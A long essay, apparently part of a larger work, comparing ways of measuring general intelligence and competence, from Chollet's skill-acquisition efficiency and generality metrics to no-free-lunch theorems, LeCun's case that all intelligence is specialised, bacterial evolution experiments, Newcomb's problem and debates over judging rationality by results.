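In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance at all, because a developer can raise a system's performance by giving it built-in knowledge or practice. With enough of either, the system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with anything new.

A program that looks up every answer in a table could get full marks on a driving-theory exam until the examiners wrote a new question. With an unlimited budget, its maker could keep adding answers so that it went on passing, but the program would never get better at questions nobody had entered. Legg and Hutter would still call a gigantic table of answers intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, because they judge an agent only by what it achieves.

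Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which depends on four things. Scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. Priors are what the system has before any practice. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the final test differ from those it met in practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

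With unlimited data, the fraction shrinks towards zero, because the amount of data can keep growing but skill can't rise above perfect. Ben needed three weeks at the customs desk where an ordinary newcomer needs eight, so if they began with the same knowledge, he is about 2.7 times as efficient. They would score the same on a test after two years on the job.

If the measure left out generalisation difficulty, a system could easily score highly by practising on problems much like those in the test. A child who practises sums such as 14 + 23 will quickly improve at sums such as 15 + 22, and so will a program that has found a shortcut for numbers of that size. A test with longer numbers or word problems separates those who have understood addition from those who haven't.

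Chollet divides the measurement into two phases. During training, the system faces a series of situations from a task. For each one, it produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do at that task so far. The skill program responds, a scoring rule grades the response, and the system uses the feedback to revise itself. During evaluation, a skill program faces new situations. The intelligence belongs to the system that writes these programs, while the programs only have skill. In one of his examples, a method for training neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. By the same reasoning, Deep Blue is a skill program, and the intelligence behind it belonged to its engineers.

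We asked earlier how much of the brain's long evolution should count when we judge how efficient a geneticist is. Chollet answers by separating two kinds of priors. A fair test has to control for prior knowledge about the world, which gives an advantage, but not for learning strategies, which are what the test is meant to measure. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four areas of knowledge that people seem to be born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A fair test for people and machines should assume only these. It can't use words, arrows, or chess, since some people will have practised them. His ARC puzzles, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids, follow these principles.

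The line between knowledge and learning strategy is blurred, as Chollet admits. The brain's navigation machinery could count as either. Ben's habit of studying his mistakes is similarly hard to classify, because it is a learning strategy that he developed while working in invoicing. His three weeks are impressive if the habit is part of his intelligence, but if it is a product of experience, his time in invoicing belongs in the denominator, and he may be no more efficient than the newcomer.

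Chollet openly disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He thinks an absolute scale of intelligence makes no sense, because even people are specialised. They are good at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions. He would measure machines over the range of tasks that people can do, and he accepts that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. His approach makes the choice of scope explicit, but the problem of weights remains, because choosing a scope gives everything outside it a weight of zero.

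Chollet's definition also allows a system to learn efficiently without being general. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* claims that on this definition a more intelligent system is also a more generally intelligent one, but that holds only if the scope is broad. A program that learned every board game in an hour and could learn nothing else would get an excellent score if the scope were board games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about ARC, which may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. It does grant that more training data won't easily satisfy Chollet's definition, which was his main goal for it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for building tests, not that it is the one true definition of intelligence.

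### Failing at easy things

A single number can hide a strange pattern of successes. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses one number for how capable an agent is and another for how general it is.

One way to measure general competence is to place tasks on a scale of difficulty and plot the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level. The agent's capability is the area under this curve. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above that has a capability of 5, and so does an agent that solves half the tasks at every level up to 10 and none above that.

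Generality depends on where the successes fall. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first calculate a quantity they call spread:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

To calculate M, we multiply each difficulty level by the share of tasks solved at that level and add up the results (strictly, M is an integral). An agent that solves everything up to some level and nothing above it has a spread of zero. Replacing some of its easy successes with the same number of harder ones raises both M and the spread. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, and a normalised version runs from −1 to +1.

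Here are three agents with equal capability on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The most general agent solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it. This also makes it predictable, since if it solves a task, it will solve every easier one. The agent with the even record ranks in the middle for generality. If it solves half the tasks at every level, it also fails half of the very easy ones, which suggests that there are kinds of task it can't do at all.

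Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly. The second agent is more general because the two tasks it fails completely are the hard ones, while the first gets every question in one subject wrong, whether easy or difficult. Counting the tasks on which each agent gets some marks would reverse the ranking, since the first gets some on all six.

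To apply this scheme to the specialist and the generalist, suppose each of the ten environments has twenty levels of rising difficulty. The specialist completes all twenty in one environment and none in the others, while the generalist completes the first five in each. The specialist then solves one task in ten at every level, which gives it a capability of 2 and a spread of 6. The generalist has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0. If half of all the tasks came from the specialist's environment, the specialist's capability would rise to 10, twice the generalist's, but its spread would also rise to 10. The spread therefore reveals gaps that an average would hide. It can't reveal them if every task comes from the specialist's environment, because the specialist fails none of those tasks.

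When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to real results, they found similar cases. They compared 48 people and 12 computer systems on letter series such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. Two simple programs that search for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed the kind of pattern they searched for and missed easy ones that didn't. Among 496 people who tried a set of mazes, about 13 per cent had a normalised generality below zero, which means that they tended to fail on the easier mazes. But on a benchmark for learning by trial and error, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

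All of this depends on the scale of difficulty. In one study, ten rats had to tell new smells from those they had met before, and the researchers measured difficulty by the number of smells to remember. Most of the rats did almost as well with many smells as with few, and so had low generality. The rats may have had odd gaps in their memory, but it seems at least as likely that the number of smells is a poor guide to what a rat finds hard. In a comparison of 419 programs that sort irises into species, a neural network was the most capable on one scale of difficulty, and a much simpler statistical method was the most capable on another. The choice of scale can therefore decide a ranking, much as the choice of reference machine does for universal intelligence.

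### Head starts, learning and breadth

None of these measures isolates direct transfer, because none compares an agent's first attempts with an ordinary beginner's. Ana's four correct forms on her first morning would raise her universal intelligence score by the same amount whether or not she had taken a course on customs forms. Chollet's measure treats her ability to spot figures that don't add up as something she already had, so a fair comparison would be with people who have it too. Generalisation difficulty captures some direct transfer within a task, since the frozen skill program has to handle unfamiliar situations without further practice.

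| Measure | Direct transfer | Faster learning | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | No | No | No, since it covers one domain at a time |
| Universal intelligence | Raises the score, but looks the same as preparation | Raises the score, because reward starts sooner | Yes, mainly over simple environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Partly, within a task | Yes | Only as far as the chosen scope extends |
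| Generality metric | Only if the tasks are new to the agent | Only if the tasks are tests of learning | Yes, up to a level of difficulty |

Only Chollet's measure is mainly about learning. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say testers could also apply their metric to learning tasks, but all their experiments test skills the subjects already had. They can use such experiments to find gaps in an agent's record, but not to distinguish transfer from coverage like Chloe's.

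Universal intelligence is a less clear case. In principle it measures breadth and includes coverage, as the gigantic table shows. But the sum runs over so many environments that no real agent could prepare for more than a tiny fraction of them. Chloe would easily beat Ben on a test made up of jobs at the freight company. Over all the environments in the formula, though, her four courses would hardly affect her total, and Ben would probably score higher because he learns faster.

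## The case that all success is specialised

Anyone who measures general competence assumes that some agents are more general than others. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that even people are general. Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, quotes him as telling an audience that "humans are highly specialized" and that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine. The second remark is a tautology, but its point is that we can't find the limits of our abilities by considering only problems we can imagine, just as a man needs a dictionary to find the gaps in his vocabulary because he already knows every word he can think of.

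LeCun and three colleagues made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They say that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made walking feel easier to people than chess, although chess is easier for a computer.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. Ordinary computer programs now beat him easily, and such programs aren't difficult to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

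A computer may not be the objective standard here. Carlsen is superb compared with a player who picks legal moves at random, and that comparison is no more human-centred than comparing him with a computer. The example also concerns how well one person does in one domain, and general competence doesn't require beating every specialist. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, although none of her distant ancestors needed them. Deep Blue would have beaten her at chess every time, but it couldn't have learned to play draughts.

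Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people are excellent at adapting, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. This claim is hard to test unless someone specifies the range beforehand. People have learned calculus, organ music and air traffic control. If those fall within the range because they draw on planning and spatial reasoning, then old abilities have carried over into new domains, which is what transfer means. If the range includes whatever people turn out to be able to learn, nothing could count against the claim. Goldfeder and colleagues accuse their opponents of similar circular reasoning, defining generality by what humans do and then finding that humans have it.

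Echolocation, which they mention as something humans can't do at a high level, is a fairer test because nobody would have counted it among human abilities. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, but they are far worse at it than bats.

### Definitions that fail

Goldfeder and colleagues then examine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general competence. They say a definition should set a feasible goal, apply only to systems that really are general, and let people measure progress towards that goal.

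They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no agent with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They judge several other definitions inconsistent, because these use the word "general" for ability at only some tasks. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can, which leaves out physical tasks and everything beyond human ability. Chollet's definition has the same problem, since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

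OpenAI's definition of general intelligence describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nobody can assess whether a system meets it, because a tester would need an ever-growing list of jobs. They call an almost identical definition by other authors inconsistent, though they do say that some definitions fail in more than one way.

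Hardly any definition of *general* intelligence could meet the first two requirements, because one that covers everything is infeasible and one that covers less is inconsistent. This follows from taking "general" to mean "covering everything", which isn't how people normally use the word. A general store doesn't stock everything, but it is still more general than a shoe shop. The verdict on Legg and Hutter also seems harsh, because their formula can rank agents that all fall far short of the maximum.

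### The no-free-lunch theorem

The charge of infeasibility rests partly on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns the search for a good value of a function when the only way to learn about the function is to try points one at a time. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the result for methods that never try the same point twice. Any two such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions on a given set of points, whatever the measure of performance.

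Suppose a cellar has three shelves, and someone wants to find a wet one. If we write 1 for wet and 0 for dry, the eight possible patterns are the eight functions from three points to {0, 1}. One searcher works from the top down, another works from the bottom up, and each stops at the first wet shelf.

| Top, middle, bottom | Looks needed from the top | Looks needed from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
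| 0, 0, 0 | No wet shelf | No wet shelf |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Each searcher needs 11 looks in total across the seven patterns that contain a wet shelf, or about 1.57 per pattern. The other four orders give the same total, because in any order the first look succeeds in four patterns, the second in two more and the third in one.

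Choosing the next shelf based on what the searcher has already found doesn't help either. If the top shelf is dry, four patterns remain. The middle and bottom shelves are each wet in two of them, so the searcher has no reason to prefer either. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this as the problem with treating all functions as equally likely, because the cases a learner has seen then provide no evidence about the cases it hasn't.

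Now suppose that water can get into the cellar only by rising through the floor. Four patterns are left: all dry, only the bottom shelf wet, the bottom two wet, and all wet. If any shelf is wet, a searcher who starts at the bottom finds a wet one at the first look. A searcher who starts at the top needs three looks, two or one, depending on the pattern, which is an average of two. This one physical law makes starting at the bottom twice as fast, on average, as starting at the top.

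Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all methods perform equally if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set of them is "closed under permutation". A set is closed in this sense if, whenever a pattern can occur, so can every pattern made by shuffling its values among the points. The flooded cellar breaks this condition because the bottom shelf can be the only wet one but the top shelf can't.

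Only 15 of the 255 sets that one can form from the eight patterns meet the condition, and the share shrinks quickly as the number of points grows. This count proves little by itself, since it treats every set as equally likely, much as the theorem treats every function. But Igel and Toussaint also report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers.

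In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls the uniform distribution over all functions a tool for proving other results and says that nobody should read the theorems as a claim that it describes the world. Hutter, who co-invented the universal intelligence measure, calls the theorem a myth with little practical importance, because people rarely need to find the maximum of a white-noise function.

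The no-free-lunch theorem does not favour specialists over generalists, because both do only as well as random guessing when performance is averaged over all functions. Showing that specialisation helps requires further facts about which problems arise. Once those facts make some functions more likely than others, specialists and generalists usually no longer perform equally well on average.

The theorem does establish that a method can beat guessing only if its assumptions suit the problem. Searching a cellar for a leak from the bottom up is specialised in this way, since it would be the worst possible order if the water came through the roof. But someone who knows that water runs downhill can check the roof and the river first, and then choose the right order for either sort of leak. The same knowledge is useful in many other domains, including gutters, boats and irrigation, though it would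 be worthless in a world without physical laws.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar case about machine learning, arguing that real problems share a lot of structure and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well. If so, a mind can be specialised relative to all conceivable functions and still be general across real-world domains. The theorem doesn't settle how many domains one set of assumptions can serve, which is an empirical question.

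### General or universal?

LeCun and Hassabis argued about this in public in December 2025. On a podcast, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves and replies. Hassabis replied online that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

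Legg and Hutter use "universal intelligence" to mean success across all computable environments, whereas Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that a finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it encounters, but held that brains are extremely general in principle because they are approximate Turing machines.

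A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited supply of memory. Some Turing machines can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right program. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do this too, so the comparison is partly right. But Deep Blue's processors could also have run any program with enough memory, so the property Hassabis appeals to doesn't distinguish a general mind from a chess machine.

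Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to learn any task, and no single program can learn them all. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each prediction. The resulting string is computable, yet the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time and memory it has. If the brain works like a computer, there is some string it would get wrong in the same way. Hassabis could reply that the same brain, wired differently, would predict that string, but somebody would have to do the wiring, so this is again a claim about what the brain could run.

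Goldfeder and colleagues answer him differently. They say that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny. A panel of ten switches has 1,024 settings, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to decide which settings turn on a lamp. A person could soon learn that the lamp comes on when more than half the switches are up. But nearly all the other ways follow no rule much shorter than a full list of the settings that turn on the lamp, and a person could learn one only by memorising the list.

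But this limit applies to every finite learner, including any computer anyone will ever build. If generality meant handling a fair share of all possible functions, people and bees would both score about zero, so the word couldn't be used to compare them. The reply answers the appeal to unlimited memory, but it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with anything else. People can also get around some of their limits. They don't have the memory to search the tree of chess moves, for example, so they built computers to search it.

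Hassabis had a better argument, which doesn't rely on Turing machines. He said it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This amounts to a transfer test for the whole species. One could object that no single person can build a 747. It took thousands of people, each with years of training in a narrow trade, so their joint achievement might be coverage like Chloe's, divided among many people. But the first aerodynamicist could not have been trained in aerodynamics.

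### Does concentration pay?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that an agent that concentrates its finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over many. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the energy available for each falls towards zero.

The argument that all success is specialised assumes that each task needs separate effort. Suppose two learners have 100 hours each. A specialist spends them all on one task, and a generalist divides them equally among ten. If practice at one task doesn't help with the others, the specialist has 100 hours of preparation for his task and the generalist has 10 for each of hers. But suppose that 80 of the hours each task requires go on skills that all ten share, such as reading and arithmetic. The generalist learns these once and has 2 hours left for each task, so she has the equivalent of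 82 hours of preparation for every task. The specialist has 100 for his own task and 80 for each of the others.

The specialist wins at his own task with or without shared preparation. With it, his lead is much smaller and he isn't very narrow. Adding more tasks of the same kind would bring the generalist down towards 80 hours, not zero. So the economic argument is strong only where there is little transfer, and it can't be used to show that transfer is low.

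Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that training a machine on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but say it can do harm when the tasks compete for space in the model or pull its settings in different directions. They cite AlphaFold, a program built and trained only to predict protein shapes, which greatly improved those predictions. They think one AI should predict protein shapes and a different one should fold laundry. That may be good engineering advice, but AlphaFold's success shows only that a specialist can be excellent, not how close a more general system could come.

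They also appeal to biology, where an organism that improves in one niche often gets worse in others. Lenski's *E. coli* have lived on a little glucose since 1988, and they are an unusually good test because biologists can thaw the ancestors and compare them with their descendants. After 20,000 generations, the populations' fitness on glucose, measured in direct competition, had risen by about 70 per cent. In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported growing the bacteria on plates with 95 different carbon sources, using a dye to detect respiration. Respiration had fallen sharply on many of them.

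Cooper and Lenski explained the losses as a trade-off, in which mutations that helped the cells use glucose damaged their ability to use other foods. Most of the losses came early, when the bacteria were improving fastest on glucose, and many populations lost the same abilities. Random damage would have accumulated more slowly and varied more between populations.

The other possible explanation is decay. If a cell never meets a certain sugar, the gene for digesting it can break without harming the cell, so natural selection won't remove the broken copy. Some of the populations had developed faults in DNA repair that can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold. If decay were the main cause, these "mutators" should have lost many more abilities than the rest. In 2000 they had lost slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

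Leiby and Marx (2014) reopened the question in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*. When they repeated the plate test, it showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had certainly improved, so the test was evidently a poor guide to growth. They therefore measured growth rates directly on a range of foods, in shaken liquid like that of the original experiment. Each case in the table is one strain on one food that its ancestor could use. The figures for mutators at 50,000 generations were calculated by subtracting the figures for the other strains from the total.

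| Strains | Cases of faster growth than the ancestor | Cases of slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| All, after 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All, after 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate, after 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, after 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had got worse. By 50,000 they had got worse more often, but only because of the mutators. Leiby and Marx concluded that decay was the main cause of specialisation. They also found that lowering the temperature from 37 to 30 degrees restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains. Damaged proteins are often less stable in the heat, so this is what one would expect if random mutations had caused the losses.

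Trade-offs still played some part. All the populations lost the ability to use ribose early, which is hard to explain by chance. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) traces another trade-off to the cells' chemistry. Bacteria that grow faster on glucose excrete more acetate, and then take longer to switch to eating it when the glucose runs out. A slower-growing type that switches quickly can therefore survive alongside them. In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), Cooper accepted that both processes had shaped the populations and that there were fewer trade-offs than he and Lenski had thought.

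The explanation matters because the economic argument needs a trade-off, in which getting better at glucose makes the bacteria worse at everything else. Decay means only that they lost abilities they had stopped using, and Leiby and Marx see comparatively little conflict between improving on glucose and staying good at other foods. A lineage that occasionally met those foods might well have kept its ability to use them while giving up little of its improvement on glucose. *Experimental Evolution Expands the Breadth of Adaptation to an Environmental Gradient* (Kurokawa, Nishimura and Ying, 2022) describes a similar experiment that supports this, in which *E. coli* that had evolved in one growth medium also did better in a range of related ones.

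Some of the gains in Lenski's populations look like transfer at the level of the lineage. For example, certain mutations improved a system that brings glucose into the cell and also carries other sugars. But the most consistent gain was on acetate, which was not new to the bacteria because they had been excreting it into their own flasks. As with Chloe, an observer has to know what the populations had already encountered before calling their success transfer.

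### Speed of learning by another name

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They reject checklists of abilities because the number of possible skills to test is effectively unlimited.

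This is the version of the transfer test that measures faster learning. At the freight company, Ben would do well by this measure, and Chloe's four good reviews wouldn't count. The paper describes its definition as closest to Chollet's, but it avoids the word "general" and rejects human ability as the benchmark. It argues that the word matters because researchers who think of humans as general may try to copy them and overlook useful things that humans can't do. One can accept that advice and still think that an agent able to learn any human task quickly deserves to be called general.

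Although their slogan is about specialisation, they expect fast learning to depend on generic knowledge, which a system would pick up from large amounts of unlabelled data, and on an internal model of how the world works, which it could use to plan. The finished skills may be as specialised as protein folding, but the knowledge behind them would be useful for many tasks. Chollet makes much the same distinction between a skill program and the system that writes it.

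Goldfeder and colleagues, unlike Chollet, give no formula that corrects for what a learner already knows. They also leave it to others to decide which tasks are useful enough to include.

Goldfeder and colleagues' measure also requires more generality than the claim that all success is specialised would allow. To rate an agent as a fast learner overall, they need its learning speeds on different tasks to be at least roughly correlated. If the claim were true of learning as well as of finished skills, Ben would have a separate learning speed for every job, and his manager could not use his three weeks at the customs desk to predict how long he would need in the warehouse.

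## The case for judging by results

People who count only results, and so rate Chloe above Ana and Ben, sometimes quote Yudkowsky's slogan that rationality is "systematized winning", where rationality means choosing well given one's goals. The slogan grew out of an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose. Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, later took it as advice for life.

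### Two boxes

The argument concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), an alien called Omega sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000 behind. Omega has been right all 100 times so far.

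Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Nothing the person does now can change what is in the opaque box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than that box alone, so he should take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, which is taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. People who take one box get more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

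The one-boxer therefore asks, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher James Joyce answers through an imaginary two-boxer, Rachel. She says the predictor knew she was the type to take the $1,000, so it never put the million there for her, and $1,000 was the most she could get. She can wish she were the other type and still think she was right to take the money. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies the one-boxers only their choice, which she could have made too. It would be different if the predictor rewarded people for having a certain gene. In his view, someone who predictably ends up worse off because of her choices alone shouldn't call herself more rational.

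Philosophers still disagree about this. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes when the predictions come from ordinary statistics about people. He argues that such predictions could be good enough to set up the puzzle, and that the person's decision would then plainly have no effect on what is in the box. An almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. The person then couldn't tell whether he was the original or the simulation, and because the simulation's choice affects what goes into the box, even causal decision theory would recommend taking only one.

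Making money in a single puzzle doesn't show that a way of choosing is good. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Those people would do very well there and badly almost everywhere else. Two-boxers say Newcomb's problem is rigged in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, pays people based on the choice it predicts they will make, regardless of how they arrive at it.

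Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds that evidential decision theory also fails to generalise. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, its followers take both, the predictor foresees this, and they end up as poor as everyone else who takes both. Greene concludes that making its followers rich in one problem counts in favour of a theory only if it also succeeds in others, which amounts to a transfer test for decision theories.

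Greene also explains why the two sides can agree about who gets rich but disagree about who is rational. If an experimenter holds the prediction fixed and varies only the act, taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. If she varies the person's way of deciding and lets the prediction depend on it, the one-boxers get richer. Competence is a lasting feature of a person, so the second experiment seems the better measure of it.

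But a way of deciding that does well on average can require odd choices in particular cases. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who can keep a ruinous secret by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under the theory Yudkowsky and Soares favour, he should refuse, because people who predictably refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. The paper calls this advice "insane", since he is already being blackmailed.

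All these comparisons assume that people have the same abilities, the same accurate beliefs and the same luck. Nobody can arrange that for two real careers, though it can be stipulated in a thought experiment.

### Winners who can't explain it

Luke Muehlhauser's *Explicit and tacit rationality*, posted on LessWrong in 2013 when he was running MIRI, contains the best argument for judging real people by their results. His main example is the American television host Oprah Winfrey, who partly credits "the energy of the universe" for her success. She grew up in Mississippi, so poor that she wore dresses made of potato sacks. A local radio station hired her while she was at high school, and she became the youngest news anchor at a Nashville television station. She later took over a Chicago talk show, which went from last to first in the ratings within months. She went on to launch a magazine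 and a cable network, and became a billionaire.

Muehlhauser doubts that talent, hard work and luck fully explain Winfrey's success. He thinks she must have made thousands of fairly good decisions, and changed course fairly quickly when she was wrong. He calls this ability tacit rationality, because people can use it without being able to explain it. Explicit rationality, such as probability theory, is what people can state and teach. Someone in the discussion *rationality and winning* describes a similar difference between an expert at rationality and an expert on it. Muehlhauser also knows managers who steadily make good decisions at work but commit basic errors in logic when they talk about anything else.

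The argument is strongest for people who make many small decisions, because luck tends to even out over thousands of choices, while anyone can win one huge bet by luck. Winfrey's talk of the universe doesn't count for much against her, since most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright either. Some successful people do have an explicit method. One of Muehlhauser's readers mentioned the actor Will Smith, who worked out with his agent what the top-grossing films had in common before looking for film roles.

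Muehlhauser thinks rapid feedback trains tacit rationality. He compares three ways to spend a year: reading and discussing essays about rationality, practising techniques from a workshop every week, and running a small business. He expects the essays mainly to improve how people talk about rationality. He expects the business to teach them almost nothing they could put into words, but to make them better at succeeding because they would soon find out when they were wrong. These are guesses, and a reader who had spent several years on start-ups disputed the last one, arguing that it can take a lot of work to find out whether an idea for a company is any good, and that a simple computer game would give much faster feedback.

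Feedback improves judgement mostly in the domain it comes from. A talk-show host can learn from ratings which guests her audience likes, but nothing about pensions. Muehlhauser cites an argument by Anna Salamon, a teacher of reasoning skills, that people can succeed without explicit rationality where feedback is plentiful and easy to get. But they need it for questions such as which investments will be safe for 40 years, because they learn the answer too late to use it. Explicit reasoning can also help people choose a domain, or find ways to get faster feedback in it.

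### Why winners are poor evidence

One of Muehlhauser's readers called his argument circular. If we assume that winners must be rational, we will find some hidden rationality in whatever they do. The reader compared this to how some economists say that people who pay $50 for a bottle of bourbon they wouldn't buy for $10 are rationally buying status. To avoid the circularity, we need a measure of good judgement that doesn't depend on success. Then we can check whether people who score well on it succeed more often.

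Another reader used invented figures to show why a few famous winners can't settle the matter. Suppose that 99 per cent of people are irrational, but only 90 per cent of millionaires are. Rational people are then eleven times as likely as the rest to be millionaires, even though most millionaires are irrational. Even a real survey with these results wouldn't prove that rationality makes people rich, since millionaires have more time and money to spend on learning to reason.

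Survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only those who succeeded, is a more serious problem. A reader called gwern argued that sensible children look at the odds of becoming a talk-show host and decide to be doctors instead. The hosts we hear about ignored those odds, but most people who did so ended up in ordinary jobs. Winfrey also had to keep taking risks long after she could have retired in comfort. Luck doesn't easily explain the thousands of small decisions in her career, but it might explain the few large gambles.

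To show how much hindsight affects these judgements, gwern asked readers whether it was rational for a LessWrong member to keep his bitcoins, before anyone knew how the gamble would turn out. The member owned more than 500 bitcoins, then worth about $120,000, and had less than $10,000 in other assets. Other readers worked through a simplified case, in which he has $10,000 in cash and 500 bitcoins at $100 each, and a year later the price is equally likely to be $10, $100 or $1,000. The table gives his total wealth at the end of the year.

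| Bitcoins he keeps | Price falls to $10 | Price stays at $100 | Price rises to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $510,000 |
| 300 | $33,000 | $60,000 | $330,000 |
| None | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If he cares only about his average wealth, he should keep all 500. But most people would feel the loss of their savings more than an equal gain. If every doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him, his best choice is to keep 300. Yet he will wish he had sold everything if the price falls, and nothing if it rises. Anyone who judges him by the result will think he made a mistake unless the price stays the same.

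Bitcoin's price passed $100,000 in December 2024, when 500 bitcoins would have been worth over $50 million. A man who had kept them all would look brilliant, but we can't judge from the 2024 price whether keeping them was sensible given what he knew in 2013.

A fairer test would include everyone who took the same kind of gamble. One reader suggested comparing the total gains and losses of large samples of rational and irrational people. The rational group might do better on average even if all the biggest winners were in the other group. A high failure rate doesn't necessarily show poor judgement, although another reader drew that conclusion after noticing that successful entrepreneurs usually fail more often than they succeed. If most people succeed with one venture in twenty, someone who succeeds with one in five is doing very well, and giving up early on a bad idea may be part of the skill.

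Even if Winfrey's success was mostly skill, that skill may not extend beyond her work. A sceptical reader asked Muehlhauser whether he expected successful entrepreneurs to have better marriages. Muehlhauser had claimed only that Winfrey must be fairly rational in some domains of her life, and the managers he describes who reason badly outside business suggest that tacit rationality can be quite narrow. His examples support a claim about competence within a domain, but he would need to know how the same people did in domains they hadn't trained in to support a claim about general competence.

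### What "systematized" adds

If rationality were simply winning, every lottery winner would be rational. The word "systematized" excludes luck, but it could mean either of two things.

Judging by results could mean judging by reliable winning. In that case, a bacterium that finds sugar again and again qualifies, and so does Deep Blue. Physical strength would count too. One of Muehlhauser's readers asked whether anyone would accept that, other things being equal, a stronger person is more rational. Another replied that rationality is only one cause of winning.

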